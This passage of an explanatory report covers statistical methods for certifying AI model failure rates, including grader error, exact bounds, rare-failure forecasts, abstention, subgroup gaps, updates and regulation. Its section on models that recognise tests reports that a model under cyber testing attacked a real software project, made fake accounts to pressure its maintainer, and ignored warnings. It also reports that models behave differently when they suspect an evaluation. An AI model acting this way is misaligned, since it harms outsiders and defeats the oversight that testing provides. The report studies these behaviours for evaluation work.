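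Chaudhary and colleagues report two-sided 95% intervals, which have slightly higher upper limits (1.2% for 300 prompts and 22% for 15). They used 200 simulated driving scenes per test to evaluate two models that answer questions about images. The table gives the intervals for the probability of a correct answer:

| Question and model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Can the car turn right? Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
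| Can the car turn right? Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Must the car stop? Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Must the car stop? Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Weather affects the results a great deal, but its effect depends on the question and the model, so no single average would describe either model well. Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's result on right turns in rain a critical safety failure. The turn was possible in all of those scenes, so the grader counted "no" as wrong. But in the example they print, the model is too cautious and advises against turning because visibility is poor. In another example, Llava sees a barrier directly ahead and says that the road is clear. That mistake could cause a crash, but it counts the same as the overly cautious answer. An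 evaluator who wants to distinguish the two errors has to give the second a higher loss.

### When the grader is wrong

A binomial interval describes how often the grader reports a failure, which may differ from how often the model fails. For example, a grader could reject a correct response if it relied on a wrong reference answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark of very difficult questions. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of them.

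False alarms make a certificate harder to get. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of good replies, a perfect model would have about 15 reported failures in 300, and the upper limit on its failure rate would be 7.6% instead of 1%. Missed failures are more dangerous because they make the model look better than it is. If the grader misses half of all failures and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 1% means a true rate of at least 2%. When failures are rare, a grader can miss half of them and still have a low overall error rate.

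The company can get an upper bound on the true failure rate by adding the grader's error rate to the failure rate it reports, because the grader either reports a failure or makes an error by missing it. Suppose the grader reports no failures in 10,000 replies, and people check 300 randomly chosen verdicts and find no errors. With 97.5% confidence in each limit, the reported rate is at most 0.04% and the grader's error rate is at most 1.2%. The true failure rate is then at most about 1.3% with 95% confidence, which is higher than the 1.0% limit the company would get if people graded 300 replies directly. Without further assumptions, the number of human checks limits how low a failure rate the company can certify with an automatic grader.

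*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) shows how to bound a fine-tuned grader's error rate from its training examples, without setting any aside. This would ordinarily be unsafe because the grader could have memorized those examples. The bound therefore adds a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the fine-tuning, since a change that fits into a few bits cannot store many answers.

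For an 8-billion-parameter grader, they compressed one such change from 576 bits to 80. If the grader makes mistakes on 10% of 10,000 training examples, their formula gives a 95% upper limit on its error rate for new examples of about 21% with the longer description and 14% with the shorter one. Across five graders and four benchmarks, the complexity of the change affected the bound more than the size of the underlying model did.

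The guarantee holds only while the model that writes the replies keeps the same parameters, system prompt and method of choosing tokens, and receives the same distribution of prompts. A company that buys a finished grader can take the simpler option of checking a random sample of its verdicts.

### Exact bounds for one prompt

Sampling can easily miss a bad reply that has a low probability. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, avoid sampling within a prompt by adding up the probabilities of individual responses. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The method arranges these responses in a tree in which each branch adds one token:

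1. Choose the most probable branch that is still unsettled.
2. If it is a complete response, have the grader check it. If it is incomplete, run the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and add a branch for each.
3. Update the bounds. The failure probability q(x) is at least the total probability of the failed responses found so far, and at most 1 minus the total probability of the acceptable ones.
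4. Stop when every unsettled branch has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or when the computing budget runs out.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the company does not owe. The model starts its reply with "No" with probability 0.6, "Yes" with probability 0.3, and something else with probability 0.1. After "No", the reply ends with probability 0.8, so the complete reply "No", which is acceptable, has probability 0.48. After "Yes", the reply ends with probability 0.5, so the complete reply "Yes", which is a failure, has probability 0.15. After these three runs of the model, the probability of failure, q(x), must lie between 0.15 and 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. Further runs narrow the range, and the bounds are certain at every stage.

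Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always choosing the most probable branch reaches a given tolerance in the fewest possible runs. But the tolerance applies to each branch separately, and many unlikely branches can have a large total probability. In a test of toxic text with Qwen2.5-14B, the final bounds on q(x) averaged 61% and 99.6%.

The method classifies a prompt as risky if q(x) is certainly above 10%, safe if certainly at most 10%, and open if the bounds allow either. It was tested on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private email addresses, insecure computer code and toxic text. On toxicity, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did, with fewer runs of the model.

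That comparison favors the tree search, because the sampling method also had to give bounds that hold with certainty, so it could count only the probabilities of the distinct responses it had drawn. An ordinary binomial test would need much less evidence. Five failures in 20 replies are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that q(x) is above 10%. With replies of at most 32 tokens, this takes no more than 640 runs, about as many as the tree search used on toxicity. The main advantage of the tree search is certainty, which matters most when an evaluator has to show that a prompt is safe.

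To extend the result to a population, Wadhwa and colleagues combined ordinary requests with added instructions meant to provoke failures. For each task, they drew 300 of these prompts, classified each one, and computed a binomial interval for the share that were risky. For Llama-3.3-70B, 155 of the 300 coding prompts were risky, so with 95% confidence at least 46% of the whole distribution is risky for that model. The lower bound for privacy was at least 42% for every model, but it was 27% for one model on code and 14% for another on toxicity. These detailed results contradict the paper's introduction, which gives 42% as the minimum for all three tasks.

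These figures count open prompts as not risky, so they can justify rejecting a model but not accepting it. On toxicity, Qwen3-4B had 54 risky prompts, 142 safe ones and 104 open ones, so the true share of risky prompts in the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 53%. A buyer who wants assurance needs an upper limit that counts the open prompts as risky.

The search also needs the model's token probabilities, so a customer cannot use it through an API that returns only text. It becomes impractical for long replies because the number of branches grows too fast. The experiments limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens, shorter than most customer service replies. At these lengths, one graphics processor could check 300 prompts in under 25 minutes for every model except the largest, which needed two processors.

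The bounds apply to the model's unaltered probabilities, but many systems adjust these before choosing a token. Chaudhary and colleagues used the tree search inside *Lumos* to measure how often Qwen3-4B reveals an email address under hostile instructions. They sampled 50 prompts for each of ten tests and averaged the bounds for individual prompts, with an allowance for sampling error. On average, the probability of a leak was between 24% and 48%. When they drew one response per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval was 1% to 6%. A certificate for a language model therefore has to specify how the system chooses tokens.

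A grader also has to check the final answer, not just the reasoning before it. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where a model's written reasoning contained a secure draft of some code. The final answer was still risky in 22% of these cases for one reasoning model and 49% for another.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million replies. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need about three million prompts without a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from much smaller tests.

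Their method relies on the failure probabilities of individual prompts. A prompt whose reply is acceptable in a test may still have a q(x) of one in a million or one in a thousand, and that difference contains information that a count of failures ignores. Let Q(n) be the value of q(x) that only one prompt in n exceeds. It is roughly the failure probability of the worst of n prompts. In the dual formula for W_α, it is the cutoff η when α = 1/n. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n,

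−log(−log Q(n)) = c + d log n,

where c and d are constants. They estimate both from the ten prompts with the highest failure probabilities in the test, then extend the line to larger n. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values in samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. This line corresponds to one of the three.

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds. The next two logarithms are about −2.7 and −1.8, which gives forecasts of 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably show no failures, even though wider use would produce some.

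Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using automatically generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, up to almost three orders of magnitude more. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores. When they forecast misuse across 90,000 requests from tests of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

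The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. They depend on only ten observations, and a small test may not contain the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because this takes a single run of the model. The chance of getting useful instructions in any form could be higher.

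The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, so it does not cover attackers who learn from earlier attempts. It also does not provide a confidence limit. The forecast is not a certificate, but a developer can use it to decide which risks to investigate before release.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A company can lower its failure rate by passing doubtful answers to a person. Each answer gets a confidence score, and the system releases it only if the score is above a threshold. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that, with a stated probability, the average loss on released answers is below a target.

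The method in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tests thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient. At each threshold, it uses the labeled cases that would be released to compute an upper confidence limit on their average loss. It stops at the first threshold whose limit exceeds the target and uses the one before it. With 1,000 released cases and 90% confidence, the simplest limit is the observed loss plus 3.9 percentage points, so certifying a loss of at most 10% requires an observed loss of at most 6.1%.

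Some targets are out of reach unless the system withholds many answers. Let m be the model's average loss, t the target and s the share of answers the system releases. Released answers contribute at most ts to the average, and withheld answers at most 1 − s if the highest possible loss is 1. Therefore m ≤ ts + (1 − s), which gives

share withheld ≥ (m − t)/(1 − t).

Kotte applies this to models that identify names of people, places and organizations in text. A model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.24, so with a target of 0.10 it has to withhold at least 0.14/0.90 = 15.6% of its answers. A 3-billion-parameter model with a loss of 0.42 has to withhold at least 35.6%. Reaching these minimums would require a score that perfectly separates the worst answers from the rest, and real scores fall far short of that. The best general score in the study measured how well ten answers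 to the same prompt agreed.

Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. With targets of at most 20%, the simplest limit certified 51 of them, and a betting test similar to the one used for adaptive audits certified 80. Most of the others failed because the model's average loss was too high. The certificates were reliable on new data from the same source. Over five repetitions with the betting test, one of 409 certified systems exceeded its target.

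The results were worse when Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for example moving from quiz questions to real search queries. The average loss on the released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 runs. Across all answers, average losses on the new datasets ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, so any method that met the target would have had to withhold at least 33% of the answers at the lowest loss and 82% at the highest. The two runs that met the target withheld nearly every answer.

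Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not help either. All seven adjustment speeds led to violations in 14 of the 16 runs. In a test of gradual change, however, adjustment had reduced violations from 15 of 25 runs to one. These tests are hard to interpret because the printed formula lowers the threshold after excessive losses, which would release more answers rather than fewer.

A stricter monitor had no violations in the same 16 runs. It releases answers only while the evidence shows that their average loss is below the target. This requires feedback on whether every answer was right, including the answers it withheld. Kotte proves that no method that gets feedback only on the answers it releases can guarantee the target under arbitrary shifts, unless it releases none. If such a method stops releasing answers to legal questions because they were poor, it cannot detect when they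 have improved. If it starts releasing them again anyway, it may exceed the target before the feedback arrives.

The target also applies to the average over all released answers, so the company could meet it while failing customers who write in Finnish, or by withholding most replies to them. To guard against this, it would have to set a threshold for each group, or check both the failure rate and the share of withheld answers by group.

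### Uneven performance behind the average

Several large studies suggest that such differences are common in language models. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured how evenly 36 models performed across the parts of 19 benchmarks. They grouped the questions in each benchmark by how similarly a model responded to them. If group i makes up a share wᵢ of the questions, the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, and its overall accuracy is ā, the group gets a weight

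pᵢ proportional to wᵢ exp(−((aᵢ − ā)/b)²),

where b depends on how widely the accuracies vary. The weights sum to 1. Their measure, called harmony, is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ divided by the logarithm of the number of groups. It is 1 when the weights are equal and falls when a few groups account for most of the weight.

Harmony varied widely between benchmarks. The researchers removed similar questions to make each benchmark more balanced and then recalculated the models' accuracy. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, which tests understanding of medical research. Some of this difference may be due to the procedure, which removed more questions from benchmarks with low harmony.

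Harmony does not show how badly a model does in its weakest area. For three equally large groups, two with 90% accuracy, it is 0.63 whether the third group's accuracy is 60% or 0%. Harmony also depends on group size, so it can be low even when accuracy is the same in every group. For example, two groups with identical accuracy that make up 80% and 20% of the questions give 0.72. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting harmony alongside average accuracy. That would warn readers that the average may be unrepresentative, but a buyer would also need the results for each group, or W_α.

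The prompts people send to a model also differ between groups and over time. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using real conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They fine-tuned 81 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one period, user group or region, and tested them on prompts from another. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base models on prompts from the new setting. GPT-4o then judged which of the two models gave the better reply.

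The models trained on the old setting lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the new prompts came from a different user group. The groups differed only in when people had started using the service and how often they used it. A loss means that a model trained on the new users' own prompts gave a better reply, but the losing reply may still have been acceptable. Two equally good models would each lose at most half of the comparisons. Seegmiller and Preum describe the result as a large drop in performance, but it doesn't measure a fall in accuracy. The study still shows that a test on one group's prompts can be a poor guide to how well a model serves another.

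Even very capable models are inconsistent on easy questions. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. This requirement lowered scores much more for the weakest of the 18 models.

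Some drop in score is inevitable when a model has to succeed several times, since a model that is right on 97% of independent tries will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The absolute scores also do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. But consistency is a more useful measure than single-try success for a company that relies on a model to repeat a simple task thousands of times.

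Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Evaluators of these models should therefore treat whether a prompt contains an image as a core attribute, and test enough prompts with images to get a separate bound for them.

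## What can make a certificate invalid after it is issued?

A certificate applies to the model version the evaluator tested and to the kind of data available at the time. Suppliers often replace a model within months, and users can start sending different inputs within days. An evaluator therefore has to keep checking whether the original test conditions still hold.

### Updates to the model

A certificate no longer applies after fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, or compression, which rounds them to save memory. It also no longer applies after a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each user's message, because a new prompt changes the answers even though the parameters stay the same. A supplier might make these changes without telling customers who use the model through an API.

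An update can make a model worse on some inputs without raising its average error. If an update to the message-sorting model lowers the error rate on short English messages from 0.05 to 0.03 and raises it on long non-English messages from 0.50 to 0.70, the average stays at 0.11 but W_0.05 rises to 0.70.

A company can limit this uncertainty without new labels by running both versions on the same inputs. If their answers differ on a share d of all inputs, the error rate of any subpopulation of size α can rise by at most d/α. For example, if the two versions agree on all 300 randomly chosen messages, d is at most 1% with 95% confidence, so W_0.2 has risen by at most 5 percentage points. Sending the same 300 messages every week gives a 95% chance of detecting a silent update that changes 1% of answers. This doesn't work for a language model that picks its tokens at random, because its replies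 differ between runs even when the model hasn't changed. The company would have to grade a fresh sample of replies instead.

A supplier may want approval for a range of updates in advance. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies this for statistical parity, the difference between two groups in how often a model gives a positive answer. The supplier names a class of models it may switch to. The auditor sees only a sample of the current model's answers and looks for models in the class whose statistical parity is within ε of the current model's. A weak audit has to find only one such model, while a strong audit has to identify all of them.

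For a finite class of N models, a weak audit provably needs on the order of (18/ε²) log(8N/δ) examples, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 5%, the formula taken literally gives about 86,000 examples for 1,000 models and 37,000 for one. The number of permitted updates therefore affects the number of examples much less than the precision ε does.

For infinite classes, the amount of data an audit needs depends on what Ajarra and Basu call the SP dimension, which counts the different ways a class can treat the two groups. They conclude that no audit is possible for classes with infinite VC dimension, such as neural networks of unlimited size. Part of the supporting argument is wrong. They claim in one lemma that the largest sets of people on which a class can produce every labeling must include members of both groups, but a class of age ranges can produce every labeling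 of two women of different ages. The exact role of the SP dimension is therefore uncertain, although by a standard result, checking every member of a richer class takes more data.

The tests used COMPAS and student records, with a small neural network or a random forest in place of a logistic regression. With 1,000 examples, the estimated parity gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 on the student records, although the paper's text describes the errors as below 0.5 points.

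A customer who already has the updated model can test it directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,500 people from each group are enough to estimate its parity gap to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The test needs no labels, because parity depends only on the model's answers, not on whether they are correct. An update that preserves parity may therefore not preserve W_α. For example, two models can each approve 40% of men and 30% of women but differ in how often they approve the right people. Ajarra and Basu extend their framework to prediction error, but their main bounds do not cover the worst subgroup.

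### Audit data that wear out

Audit data become less reliable each time someone uses them to choose between models. Suppose a supplier tests 20 versions of a model on the same 1,000 messages, 50 of which are long and non-English, and keeps the version with the lowest error rate on those 50. If every version has a true error rate of 0.50 on such messages and the versions make independent mistakes, the chosen version will have an observed rate of about 0.37. If the supplier chose by overall error rate instead, and every version had a true overall rate of 0.11, the observed rate would be about 0.09. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the bias, but it is still largest for small groups.

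The evaluator can limit the problem by keeping the audit data secret and telling the supplier only whether each version passed. If the supplier also stops at the first pass, ten attempts can involve at most ten different models, because each new version depends only on the fact that all the earlier ones failed. Testing each at 99.5% confidence then keeps the overall chance of a false certificate at or below 5%, but makes the margins about 57% wider than for a single test at 95%. If the supplier continues after a pass, each sequence of passes and failures can lead to a different next model, so ten rounds could involve 1,023 models, and keeping the same 5% limit would make the margins about 2.4 times as wide as for a single test. Revealing detailed scores would allow many more possible models.

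Publishing audit questions and answers online can cause a different bias, because they can enter the training data of later models, which may then reproduce the answers from memory. If a fifth of the audit messages have leaked and the model gets all of those right, a true error rate of 0.11 would be measured as 0.088. The estimate of W_α can be much further off if the leaked cases come mostly from one group.

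Private data can leak too, because a supplier may store the inputs that customers send through its API. The safest audit cases are ones that did not exist when the supplier trained the model, like the photographs in the police test. For later versions, the evaluator needs new cases, or a contract that bars the supplier from training on the old ones.

### Monitoring a changing world

New kinds of input or changed outcomes can take a model outside the uncertainty set its certificate covers. If labels keep arriving, the company can watch for this with the betting test described earlier for adaptive audits. It can check the test after every case without raising the risk of a false alarm.

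However, this alarm is slow after a long period of good performance. In the earlier example, the required accuracy was 90% and a stake of 20 was enough to reject the model. After 100 cases with a 5% error rate, the stake has typically shrunk from 1 to about a hundred-millionth. If the error rate then jumps to 30%, the stake takes around 140 more cases to reach 20, whereas a fresh test takes about 20. To shorten this delay, the company can start a new test each month. Allowing the k-th test a false-alarm probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)) keeps the total below 5%. The company also needs a separate test for each group it wants to protect, with the allowed false-alarm probability divided among them.

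Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use bets to decide which answers to release. Their example is a hospital with its own clinical language model, which it updates every week. A contract requires that at most 5% of released answers fail a rule-based check of dosages, contraindications and citations. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers each question five times, and the share of answers that agree becomes the confidence score.
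2. For each of 15 possible score thresholds, the method keeps a stake that bets against the hypothesis that releasing answers at this threshold is unsafe. With a limit of 5% and a bet of one half, a released answer that passes the check multiplies the stake by 1.025, and one that fails multiplies it by 0.525. Withheld answers leave it unchanged.
3. A threshold is certified once its stake is high enough. If the total permitted error is 5%, this takes a stake of about 494, or 252 passing answers in a row. Each failure adds about 26 to the number of passing answers needed.
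4. The hospital uses the most lenient certified threshold. If none is certified, it releases nothing.

If the true failure rate at a threshold is exactly 5%, the stake does not grow on average, because 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1. Khosravi and Huo prove that, with high probability, the share of failures among released answers stays close to the limit at every moment. The permitted excess over the limit shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of answers released so far.

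That is weaker than the contract, which allows no excess. The proof also requires that failure rates change only slightly between restarts of the test. After a sudden change, a threshold certified on older evidence could stay in use although it is no longer safe. As described, the check runs before the hospital decides whether to release an answer, so the hospital could simply block every answer that fails. The method is more useful when the verdict comes later, for example from a doctor's review.

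Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 480 streams drawn from eight benchmarks, and the failure rate never exceeded the limit. At the limits for which they give detailed results, from 5% to 25%, the method released between 29% and 72% of the answers. They also arranged questions in 16 deliberately unfavorable orders. The failure rate again stayed within the limit, but in nine of those orders the method released no answers. This contradicts their statement that the method stayed within the limit and released answers in every setting.

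A system that never answers meets any limit on errors. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore also require the system to answer at least a stated share of the new questions. They assume that the mix of questions changes but the chance of an error on each question does not. They use labeled old cases to bound the error rate and unlabeled new cases to bound the share answered. Of 1,024 artificial settings, their method certified 583 when it was given the exact change in how common each kind of question was, but only eight when it had to estimate that change. None of these certificates was wrong. When they moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news, the method refused to certify the system. Such a refusal gives an operator a reason to collect labels from the new setting.

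### Models that recognize tests

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. This became a practical concern after a July 2026 incident described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with the usual cyber safeguards turned off.

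The full investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), included a simulated replay. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. The model continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 samples. Yet when asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. A test made up of questions can therefore poorly predict what a model does during a long task.

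Eight models were tested in 100 simulated security exercises to see how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Among the later Claude models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

In their written reasoning, the later Claude models also suggested much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model respects limits. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. Their results also do not show that the newer models would attack if they did not suspect a test. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the models' suspicion while keeping the task the same.

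Suspicion can also bias results the other way. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated, so the model might attack less often when the targets are real. All of this evidence comes from security exercises and relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determines their behavior. UK AISI urged caution about earlier sabotage tests for similar reasons.

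A certificate can become much weaker if the model recognizes test cases. Suppose a model passes all 300 test cases, which would normally put its failure rate below 1.0% with 95% confidence. If it recognized 270 of them as tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes a test, only the other 30 are informative about ordinary use. The upper limit is then 9.5%. If it recognized all 300, the test provides no upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

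A frozen model gives each answer with the same probability whenever it receives the same input, including the system prompt and earlier messages, so it can behave differently under test only if the test inputs differ from real ones. Evaluators can avoid this by drawing audit cases at random from real use and sending them to the model in the same way as other inputs. This works well for customer messages and X-rays. It is much harder for rare and dangerous situations, which evaluators have to simulate, and for agents, whose actions during a test could harm real people.

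### What regulators require

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to address several of these problems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The law sets no numerical minimum, and according to the Commission's *Recital 74* page, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Article 15 also requires suppliers to state the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe performance for specific groups of people where appropriate.

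These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include some kinds of biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems that follow an official harmonized standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, so suppliers still had no official method for measuring robustness.

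The amendment also makes subgroup audits easier. The original Act gave suppliers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that legal basis to organizations that use such systems, including hospitals, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI-enabled medical devices. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers report performance, with confidence intervals, for subgroups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race and disease severity. The recommendation is not legally binding, and it concerns named groups, so a manufacturer could follow it without estimating W_α.

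The FDA handles updates through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorized in 2022. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Similarly, the EU Act does not require a new assessment when a system that keeps learning changes in ways the supplier specified at the first assessment.

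Both arrangements resemble the advance approval that Ajarra and Basu study, except that the supplier still tests each new version. Setting the pass mark in advance also prevents the supplier from choosing it after seeing the results. But a supplier's tests may not include a particular hospital's patients, so a hospital that relies on its own certificate must repeat its audit after each update.
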